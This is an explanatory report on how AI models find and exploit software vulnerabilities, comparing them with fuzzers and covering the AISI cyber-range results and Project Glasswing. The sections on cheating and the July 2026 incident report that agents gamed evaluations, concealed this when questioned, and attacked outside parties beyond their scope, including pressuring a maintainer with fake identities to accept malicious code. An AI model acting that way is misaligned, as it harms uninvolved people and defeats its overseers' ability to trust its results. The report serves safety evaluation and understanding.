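| 24 combinations on one web service (Galea Curmi and Wilde) | Each model reviewed its own reports | 5.5% to 34.5%, including unresolved reports |
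| Rule-based search of 14 projects (Wu and colleagues) | A model's judgement | 1,099 of the 2,125 tested (52%) |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable. Wu and colleagues' 1,099 rejected findings include real bugs that an attacker could not exploit. Another 382 remained undecided, and 644 produced a crash or other evidence when the code ran. Anthropic sends its most serious findings to outside reviewers first, so the 9.2% false-positive rate may not apply to the 21,119 candidates they had not reviewed by late May 2026. If it did, about 1,900 of those would be false.

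The share of reports that are false also depends on the code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 100 of them flawed, and a model catches half of the flaws but wrongly reports 1% of the sound functions. It produces 50 true reports and 99 false ones. Once the developers have fixed 90 of the flaws, the model, with the same error rates, produces about five true reports and 100 false ones. A well-tested project should therefore get a higher share of false reports than a neglected one.

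Asking a model to check its own work helps, but the model also discards some real flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the models reviewed their own reports and rejected 1,232 of them. A later, more careful review found that 680 of the rejected reports were true. Many of these repeated a finding the model had kept elsewhere, but the models still discarded about a tenth of the real flaws they had found.

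Consulting several models may not solve this. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, asked three models whether particular flaws were exploitable and took the majority verdict. HackerOne found that this barely helped because the models tended to be wrong about the same cases.

Agents can also be wrong about whether an attack has worked. Peng and colleagues tested penetration-testing systems by having them find a flag, a secret piece of text that proves a break-in. Eight of the 13 open-source systems reported a false flag on at least one challenge, sometimes because they mistook other text for it. Switching to stronger models did not end the problem. The researchers could reject the false flags because they knew the real ones. A criminal's agent would have no known answer to check against, and might stop before it had achieved anything.

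### Whether models find the same flaws

In November 2026 Echo, a software security company, published a test in which Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 searched the same three open-source projects, two Java libraries and one JavaScript package, and mostly found different flaws. The models produced 446 reports. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo removed duplicates, false positives, documented behaviour and flaws that no attacker could reach, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

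Echo concludes that a company relying on one model could miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. Echo has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a service that runs several models. In the company's announcement, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), an Echo researcher calls asking which model is best "the wrong question".

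The small overlap could mean that each model is good at finding flaws the others can't find. It could also mean that each model found only a small share of the flaws present, which alone would explain why their lists rarely matched.

A simple calculation shows how well the second explanation fits. If the projects contained 288 issues and each model had a one-in-six chance of finding each issue, then on average 100 issues would appear on only one model's list, 20 on two and one or two on all three. Echo's counts were 100, 20 and 1. The figure of 288 is only an illustration, since real issues differ in difficulty. But three models with identical abilities could have produced these counts by chance, so the counts are not evidence that the models have complementary strengths, though they don't rule it out.

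Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that each model ran once per project. The small overlap could therefore come from differences between the models or from variation between runs of the same model. Running each model several times would have helped to separate these explanations. If two runs of Mythos had overlapped as little as a run of Mythos and a run of GLM-5.3, the choice of model would hardly have mattered.

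Some of the 121 issues weren't real, and false reports reduce the overlap if different models make different mistakes. The models rated 55 issues as high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit all of them. The exploits failed for 13 issues, 11 issues did less damage than reported, and 31 kept their rating. GLM-5.3, one of the tested models, wrote the exploits. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview judged severity much better, exactly matching human reviewers' ratings in 89% of 198 reports.

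### What happens when the same model searches again

Wu and colleagues ran the repeat test that Echo left out. They had a small model, gpt-5-mini, examine the same 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image library, ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 flaws. Together the runs reported 243 distinct flaws, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. Any single run reported about 79% of the flaws that another had reported.

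The flaws reported by different models overlapped almost as much as those reported in repeated runs of the same model. One run of gpt-5-mini reported 78% of the flaws that the much stronger GPT-5.5 did, and ten runs together reported at least 97%. Using a different model therefore added hardly more flaws than running the same one again. Five runs of gpt-5-mini cost about $800, while one run of GPT-5.5 cost about $900.

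This supports thin coverage as the explanation, but Wu and colleagues gave every model the same list of places to examine, while Echo's models had to decide where to look. Smith describes a flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it while looking for a different kind of attack. Together with HackerOne's result, this suggests that models often agree when they judge the same code and that much of the disagreement comes from where they look and what they look for.

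Repeated runs can't find vulnerabilities in code that the model is never shown. The tested version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public, but only five were on the list of suspicious places given to the model. A typical run found one of those five, and the ten runs together found four.

Galea Curmi and Wilde let models choose more freely and ran each of their 24 combinations twice. Together the combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws, and the best one found 60% of them. Only 14% of the flaws were unique to one model, compared with 83% in Echo's study. Much of that difference arises because a flaw is less likely to remain unique when 24 models search for it than when three do. Two runs of the same combination shared between 35% and 83% of the flaws that either found, so part of the apparent difference between models is again a difference between runs.

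There are probably real differences between systems too. Wu and colleagues ran five set-ups on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, which contained 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. The best set-up found 33 of them, and all five together found 43. The set-ups used different search methods as well as different models, so the 10 additional flaws may have been found because of the methods.

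Findings that recur may be more trustworthy. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each model five times on the same JavaScript code. Of the models' reports that matched those of Snyk's own conventional scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of their other reports, half appeared in only one run and 14% in all five. Some of these other reports may be real flaws that the scanner missed, so recurrence can suggest that a finding is correct but can't settle it. Results also vary with the task. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three attempts, and the researchers compared most of them to a coin flip.

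### Fuzzers vary too

Low agreement between runs is normal for any search that depends on chance. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) reports 20 separate 23-hour runs of the fuzzer AFL++ on poppler, a library for PDF files. The least successful run found one distinct bug and the most successful found 13.

Comparing single runs can even make the worse tool look better. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) describes a comparison of AFL with a variant called AFLFast on a small programming tool. In one run of each, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. Over 30 runs, the median was 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three-fifths of the 32 papers the researchers reviewed seemed to compare single runs, as Echo did eight years later.

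Variation between runs matters less in practice for a fuzzer than for a language model agent, because a fuzzer takes little compute to run continuously and saves the inputs that reach new code. An agent starts from scratch each time unless its scaffold keeps a record of earlier runs.

An exploit library hardly varies. Two people with the same version of Metasploit have the same modules and gaps, so a defender can test a network with exactly the public exploits an attacker would use. However, a defender can't predict what an attacker's language model agent will find.

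### One success or all the flaws

An attacker usually needs only one flaw that works, so inconsistency is often tolerable. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its runs has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. If it attacked 1,000 similar servers once each, it would break into about 250. False reports waste little more than computing time, except on a live target, where failures can alert the owner. However, the models Erdem tested usually made their first successful exploit within 15 to 30 seconds, and GPT-4o-mini's varied routes would make its attacks harder to recognise from a fixed pattern.

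In the illustration with 288 issues, a defender who ran one model once and fixed everything it found would remove 48, but an attacker's run on the repaired code would still find about 40. After ten runs by the defender, the attacker would find about eight, and after 20 runs about one. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so the last few would take longer to clear than in this illustration.

The illustration is also too pessimistic because it counts every issue as useful to an attacker. Echo confirmed only 31 of its 121 issues as highly severe. The defender can also search for issues before releasing the software, and each fix protects against every attacker.

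The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Combining the three runs substantially increased the number of vulnerabilities found for most models, but it also increased the number of findings that someone had to review, as PentesterLab (2026) points out. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, 38 confirmed flaws were each reported by only one model, so a defender who saved time by ignoring such reports would have missed them.

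## Tests on simulated company networks

An intruder with one working exploit usually still has to find the other machines on a company's network, move between them and gain more rights. Researchers test whether agents can do this on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attack or defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, ran a series of these tests in 2026. In April the best model finished three of its ten runs on a weakly defended network. By December a newer model had finished all 12 of its runs on a much harder one.

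### What a range measures

In most of the experiments described so far, an agent gets one task at a time, such as triggering a flaw or writing an exploit for it. AISI also has many tests of this kind, in which an agent must break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a flag. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute also began building cyber ranges because the single challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

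Ranges also test whether an agent can recover from its mistakes, which greatly affects its chance of finishing a long attack. With a 90% chance of success at each of 32 steps, an agent that stops at its first failure finishes about 3% of the time. If it notices every failure and gets one more try, its chance of success rises to 99% at each step and about 72% overall. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first, which is optimistic.

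The security company Irregular built a test around complete attack scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that earlier models often did well on separate tasks but failed when they had to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors.

### The Last Ones

According to The Decoder, AISI's first company network, The Last Ones, has around 20 machines in four sections, and the agent starts without any passwords. It does start with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside. The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

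AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and finished no runs. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, in 2 of 10 runs.

Results on single tasks would not have predicted performance on The Last Ones very well. On AISI's hardest single tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. But in ten runs, GPT-5.4 never finished The Last Ones, which requires a model to link easier tasks together.

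Ten runs are too few to rank the models that finished. A model that succeeds in three of ten runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. The figures also changed within weeks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version failed every time, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

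AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The models were still making progress when they reached the limit, so a higher one would probably have raised all these scores.

The Last Ones was also an easy target because it had no defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

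### Zero Energy

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network that was meant to be secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers also worked through the likely threats to the network.

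The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately include a way in. Designers of an ordinary range plant a series of weaknesses, so they know that a solution exists. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices, and any route through it had to come from weaknesses its designers had overlooked or thought harmless, which is much closer to what a real attacker faces.

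AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the cyber range "to hold for a lot longer".

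Both successful models cost between $10 and $11 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its median cost would cover less than three and a half hours of a human expert's work at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed. These costs include only the use of the models, not the staff who set up the test.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be as low as about 74%. Even so, it was far more consistent than Mythos Preview had been on the easier network in April, and more consistent than any of the small models that Erdem ran against a single practice server.

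The models differed more on Zero Energy than on simpler tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates on single tasks for two of the three models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% in simulated network attacks, and they scored 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

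### How far the Zero Energy result extends

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop people using them for attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect what a member of the public could do with the same models. They are better evidence of what the models can do for someone who gets around the safeguards, or for an organisation with special access. (AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities.)

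A setup error also gave the agents more access at the beginning than AISI had intended, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls a head start. A real intruder would first have to gain that access some other way. If the error affected every run, though, it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

The lack of active defenders may be the biggest gap in these tests. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, but no security team was watching it. A median run of 15.4 hours would give such a team a long time to notice and respond. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was hardly better at a skill it would need against active defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need defenders who can detect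 and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

Irregular also reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning ones set up to resist attack as well as possible. Three months later, the model had beaten Zero Energy in every completed run. Both findings can be right, because the targets differed, "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the agents on Zero Energy had extra access.

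### Tools that the models built

The models succeeded on Zero Energy by doing things an exploit library cannot do. According to AISI, they used known tools but also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before.

An agent that can repair tools can make better use of a library such as Metasploit, and one that can build tools can continue when the library contains nothing suitable. Many of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested identified the right flaw but then got stuck without a working exploit.

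Building tools is especially useful on a network like Zero Energy, because a carefully maintained network should have few unpatched flaws for stored exploits to use. A fuzzer might help find a new flaw in one program, but it can't move from one machine to the next. Metasploit has modules for many later steps of an intrusion, but a person or agent has to choose them and decide what to do with the results.

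Existing tools may still have been important. Testing the same models with only existing tools, and having human testers attack the same network with Metasploit, would show how much the new tools added.

### How quickly the models are improving

AISI also tracks progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it can complete at a given success rate, which AISI sets at 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

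In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, although AISI could not tell whether their results marked the start of a faster trend.

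Other researchers have found similar rates. The AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

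The exact figures are uncertain, partly because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the upper limit of its ability. However, the trend does not depend on any one model, since leaving one out changes the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

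AISI also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges. This cap keeps older and newer models comparable but understates what the newer ones can do. Without the cap, the newer models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Time horizons are calculated from single tasks, because two cyber ranges were too few to base a trend on. They therefore measure how hard a problem a model can solve, and are only indirect evidence of how well it can run a whole intrusion.

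### Cheating in the tests

A successful run is evidence of ability only if the agent did what the test was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI counts a model as cheating when it breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of a task to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

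Attempts to cheat commonly included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software in case it leaked the answer. AISI used another language model to look for such attempts in records of the runs. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring model can miss cases. More capable models did not generally cheat more often, and AISI takes this as a sign that the details of training matter more than ability.

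Asking the models about the cheating was not a reliable check, because they did not always disclose it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found that agents can use their tools to cheat in tests.

AISI's staff read through the records of runs before publishing any capability figures, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a result. This check is harder in one respect on Zero Energy because, unlike ranges with a planted route, it has no intended solution that reviewers can compare with what the agent did. They have to judge whether an unexpected route stayed within the rules.

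A fuzzer can also produce a misleading success, such as a crash caused by a mistake in its harness rather than by the code under test. But it can't search the internet for an answer or attack the scoring computer.

### The July 2026 incident

A week later, one of AISI's tests went more seriously wrong when agents took actions on the open internet against real people and organisations that nobody had asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, during an exercise that compared two ranges using seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

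AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These numbers do not give a reliable rate for either model. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent.

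AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within its scope. But this can't be the whole explanation, since agents did the same in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agents treated the targets as real and when they treated them as part of the exercise.

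Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Fuzzers and exploit modules can do unintended damage too. A fuzzer can overload a system, and a Metasploit user can enter the wrong address or crash a service that people depend on. But a fuzzer sends inputs only where its harness directs them, and an exploit module attacks the target its user set, so neither can switch to attacking someone else's system in order to finish the job.

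This matters to penetration testers, who may attack only the systems their client has agreed to. They can keep Metasploit within those limits by choosing targets carefully, but a written instruction may not be enough to restrain an agent, and the surrounding network has to block everything else. AISI has since begun adding finer internet access controls to its ranges, along with monitoring that can stop an agent during a run.

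## Searches of real software and what maintainers report

AISI built its networks for testing. Since early 2026, AI companies and software developers have also run language models on software that millions of people use, and have found thousands of real flaws. Nobody planted these flaws, and a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. But nobody gave a fuzzing team or human auditors the same budget to search the same code, so the results don't show how much another method would have found.

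The best-documented searches used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Carlini and colleagues asked each agent, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability in a copy of a program that was isolated from the internet. They report that the model found almost all of the flaws it identified without further human help.

### What the OpenBSD search cost

The most serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was 27 years old and let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. It combined two mistakes. OpenBSD failed to check one number in an incoming message, which was normally harmless. Elsewhere, the code would crash if that number was both below one value and above a higher one. That should be impossible, but computers store such numbers in a fixed amount of space, so very large ones wrap round, like a car's mileage counter returning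 to zero, and a number far outside the expected range could meet both conditions.

The run that found this flaw cost under $50. That price is misleading because it leaves out the rest of the search, about a thousand runs that cost almost $20,000. Someone who bought a single run, at an average of about $20, would almost certainly not have found the flaw.

However, each agent started with a different file, so most of the other runs weren't failed attempts to find the same flaw. The $50 is roughly the cost of examining one file, and the $20,000 is the cost of searching many files without knowing which contained the flaw. The larger sum also paid for several dozen other findings, most of them less serious. If there were 40, they cost about $500 each.

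Finding a flaw like this one may cost more than $20,000. That figure covers the use of the model but not the work of checking and reporting its findings. Anthropic also searched many other projects, and Carlini and colleagues chose to describe OpenBSD after seeing the results, so a full estimate would include the cost of searches that found nothing comparable.

### Why fuzzers missed the FFmpeg flaw

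Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video library, which fuzzers had tested for years. FFmpeg's developers have since fixed it.

A frame of video can consist of several slices. FFmpeg numbers them and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The largest number the table can hold is 65,535, which FFmpeg also uses to mean "no slice". This is harmless in ordinary video, which has only a handful of slices per frame. But if a frame has enough slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an area outside the picture as part of that slice and writes to memory it shouldn't.

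Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme giving selected organisations access to the model. A frame with 11 slices runs the same code as a frame with ten, so a coverage-guided fuzzer discards it. In the four-byte example, each correct byte led the fuzzer to new code and brought it closer to the crash. To trigger this bug, it would have to add tens of thousands of slices without reaching new code along the way.

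Some fuzzers, such as AFL, keep a rough count of how often each step in the code runs. AFL treats all counts of 128 or more as the same, so the count stops helping long before it reaches 65,535. Fuzzers also favour small files that run quickly, and a frame with this many slices is large and slow to process. Specialists could write a fuzzer that tries extreme numbers of slices, but only if they already suspected the mistake, and reaching that point takes most of the work.

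Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a Firefox bug that appeared only when a web page contained a table with more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed it for years, although a very short page can trigger it.

These cases show that coverage-guided fuzzing has a blind spot, but not how many flaws it misses. The developers picked them as examples partly because fuzzers had missed them. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

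### Firefox

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, published the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla broke the total down by how people had found the bugs:

| Source of the bug report | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
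| Other language models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview found almost three-quarters of these bugs, but it was searching much of the code for the first time, whereas Mozilla had spent years fixing the bugs that fuzzers could find. Mozilla also put far more effort into the new method that month. The internal methods that didn't use language models still found more bugs than Firefox's total in an ordinary month of 2025.

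The comparison with fuzzers is also less clear because Mozilla's engineers built their agent system on top of their fuzzing infrastructure. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the code without running any tests and produced too many false positives for the approach to be practical.

The agents were particularly useful for finding sandbox escapes. Firefox runs each website's code in a restricted process, the sandbox, and an attacker who has taken over that process still has to escape from it. Mozilla's engineers say the flaws that allow an escape are notoriously hard to find with fuzzing. They also saw the agents repeatedly try one type of escape that earlier security work had made impossible.

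Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It generally bases a high rating on the type of memory error and doesn't build an exploit to check. Most of these bugs would not be enough on their own to take over a computer.

More recent figures are harder to compare because Mozilla has changed how it numbers bugs. Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 publicly numbered vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In Firefox 150, Mozilla had grouped 316 internally discovered bugs under three numbers. It now publishes a separate advisory for each bug, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, so a rise in the official count could be partly or wholly due to this change.

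In November, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Cyber had also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Seven months of searching had evidently not found all of Firefox's flaws.

### Project Glasswing, Linux and OpenSSL

Project Glasswing, the access programme, began with large companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco, and more than 40 other organisations. After a month, about 50 partners had found over 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical severity, according to the May update of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'.

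Outsiders can't check most of this. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, a partner that finds a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it leaves no public record. The open-source part of the work is easier to follow, because Anthropic publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

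| | 22 May | 2 November | Average weekly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | About 640 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | About 190 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | About 150 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | About 23 |

The first row is a poor measure of success because it counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that a model produced, before anyone has triaged them. The totals cover all of Anthropic's models, not only Mythos Preview.

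Outside firms judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be real. That figure includes flaws someone had already reported and ones the maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. Almost two-thirds of the reports sent to maintainers had not gone through this review. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

By November, Anthropic's public list included two Linux kernel flaws and one in OpenSSL with official vulnerability numbers. These are minimum counts, because many other findings remain secret until their disclosure period ends. Mythos Preview had also combined several Linux flaws, which the developers have fixed, to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account. According to OpenAI figures reported by EconoTimes, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and wrote 948 working exploits that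 gave a user more rights. Because the model reproduced these flaws rather than discovering them, the figures are mainly evidence of skill at writing exploits.

Mythos Preview was not the only system finding such flaws. According to VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and attacks, the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

Anthropic's list also contains many flaws that a crash detector would miss. Some let people bypass a login or make a program accept a forged certificate, the digital document that shows a website is genuine. Mythos Preview built an exploit for a certificate flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL. The flaw could have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. To find this flaw, a fuzzer would need an oracle that checks whether the library should have accepted the certificate.

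### How many flaws are serious, and how many are fixed?

The strongest evidence for the model's severity ratings comes from 198 reports that reviewers also rated. The model's rating matched the reviewers' exactly in 89% of these reports and was within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated from this that the remaining findings included over a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

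Reviewers later agreed less often with the model's severity ratings. By late May, they had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but rated only 1,094 high or critical, so about 31% of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. If the earlier 89% agreement had held for this larger group, that share would have been at most 11%.

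Maintainers lowered the ratings further. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3% there. This set was small and already public, so it may not represent the rest. Maintainers know better than a general-purpose model how people use their software and which parts an attacker can reach. The early check probably made the model's ratings look more reliable than they are.

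In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. In November, they had patched about 1.7% of all potential vulnerabilities and 12% of those reported to them. The 12% figure is a fairer measure of the maintainers' work, since they can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about, while the 1.7% figure shows how far the whole process lags behind the search.

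VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number, 217 fixes. This number comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists each finding the company has reported or plans to report, whereas 629 comes from the company's summary. In September the ledger showed 202 fixes and the summary 421, so over the next two months the ledger's count rose by 15 and the summary's by 208. KIberblick checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's data and concluded that it was partly justified and partly based on a misreading.

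Anthropic acknowledges that its counts are imperfect and may miss flaws that maintainers fixed without announcing the fix. But the discrepancy makes it hard for outsiders to audit the programme. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier objected to the company's lack of detail and thought there was "something fishy about the data".

Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger so that it can later prove it hasn't changed the details. This can show that a finding is genuine, but not whether the examples in an announcement are typical. By November, Anthropic had withdrawn 419 entries and marked 1,654 as duplicates. Some duplicates may be flaws that other people had also found, which means attackers could find them too.

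### Could other models have found the same flaws?

In April 2026, the security company Semgrep tested whether other models could find two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, the one in OpenBSD and another in the operating system FreeBSD. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each made eight attempts at each flaw.

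The models first received the whole file containing the flaw. In 80 attempts, they named the right function as their main finding only three times and never explained the flaw completely. Some also mentioned the right function as a secondary suspicion, as Qwen did in seven of its eight attempts on OpenBSD.

The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the flawed function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified at least an important part of the problem in all 32 attempts. Gemini found nothing useful in the OpenBSD function, but recognised that the FreeBSD function was faulty in all eight attempts.

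AISLE had concluded the opposite after its own replication, in which other models reliably found the flaws. According to Semgrep, AISLE had given the models a precise description of how the flaw worked, and recognizing a flaw from a description is far easier than discovering it. Both companies sell tools for finding flaws, so neither is neutral.

The disagreement is largely about how much help is fair. Giving a model the right function tells it where to look, but a scaffold could split any program into functions and show the model each one. This would be a practical way to search only if the model could also recognise that the other functions were sound, because a model that called every function suspicious would find every flaw but would not narrow the search. Neither result shows whether models can make this distinction.

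Semgrep's test also doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better, because Semgrep gave the five models a simple request to examine the code, while Anthropic's agents could run the program and test their guesses. Eight failures are weak evidence, since a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts would fail eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

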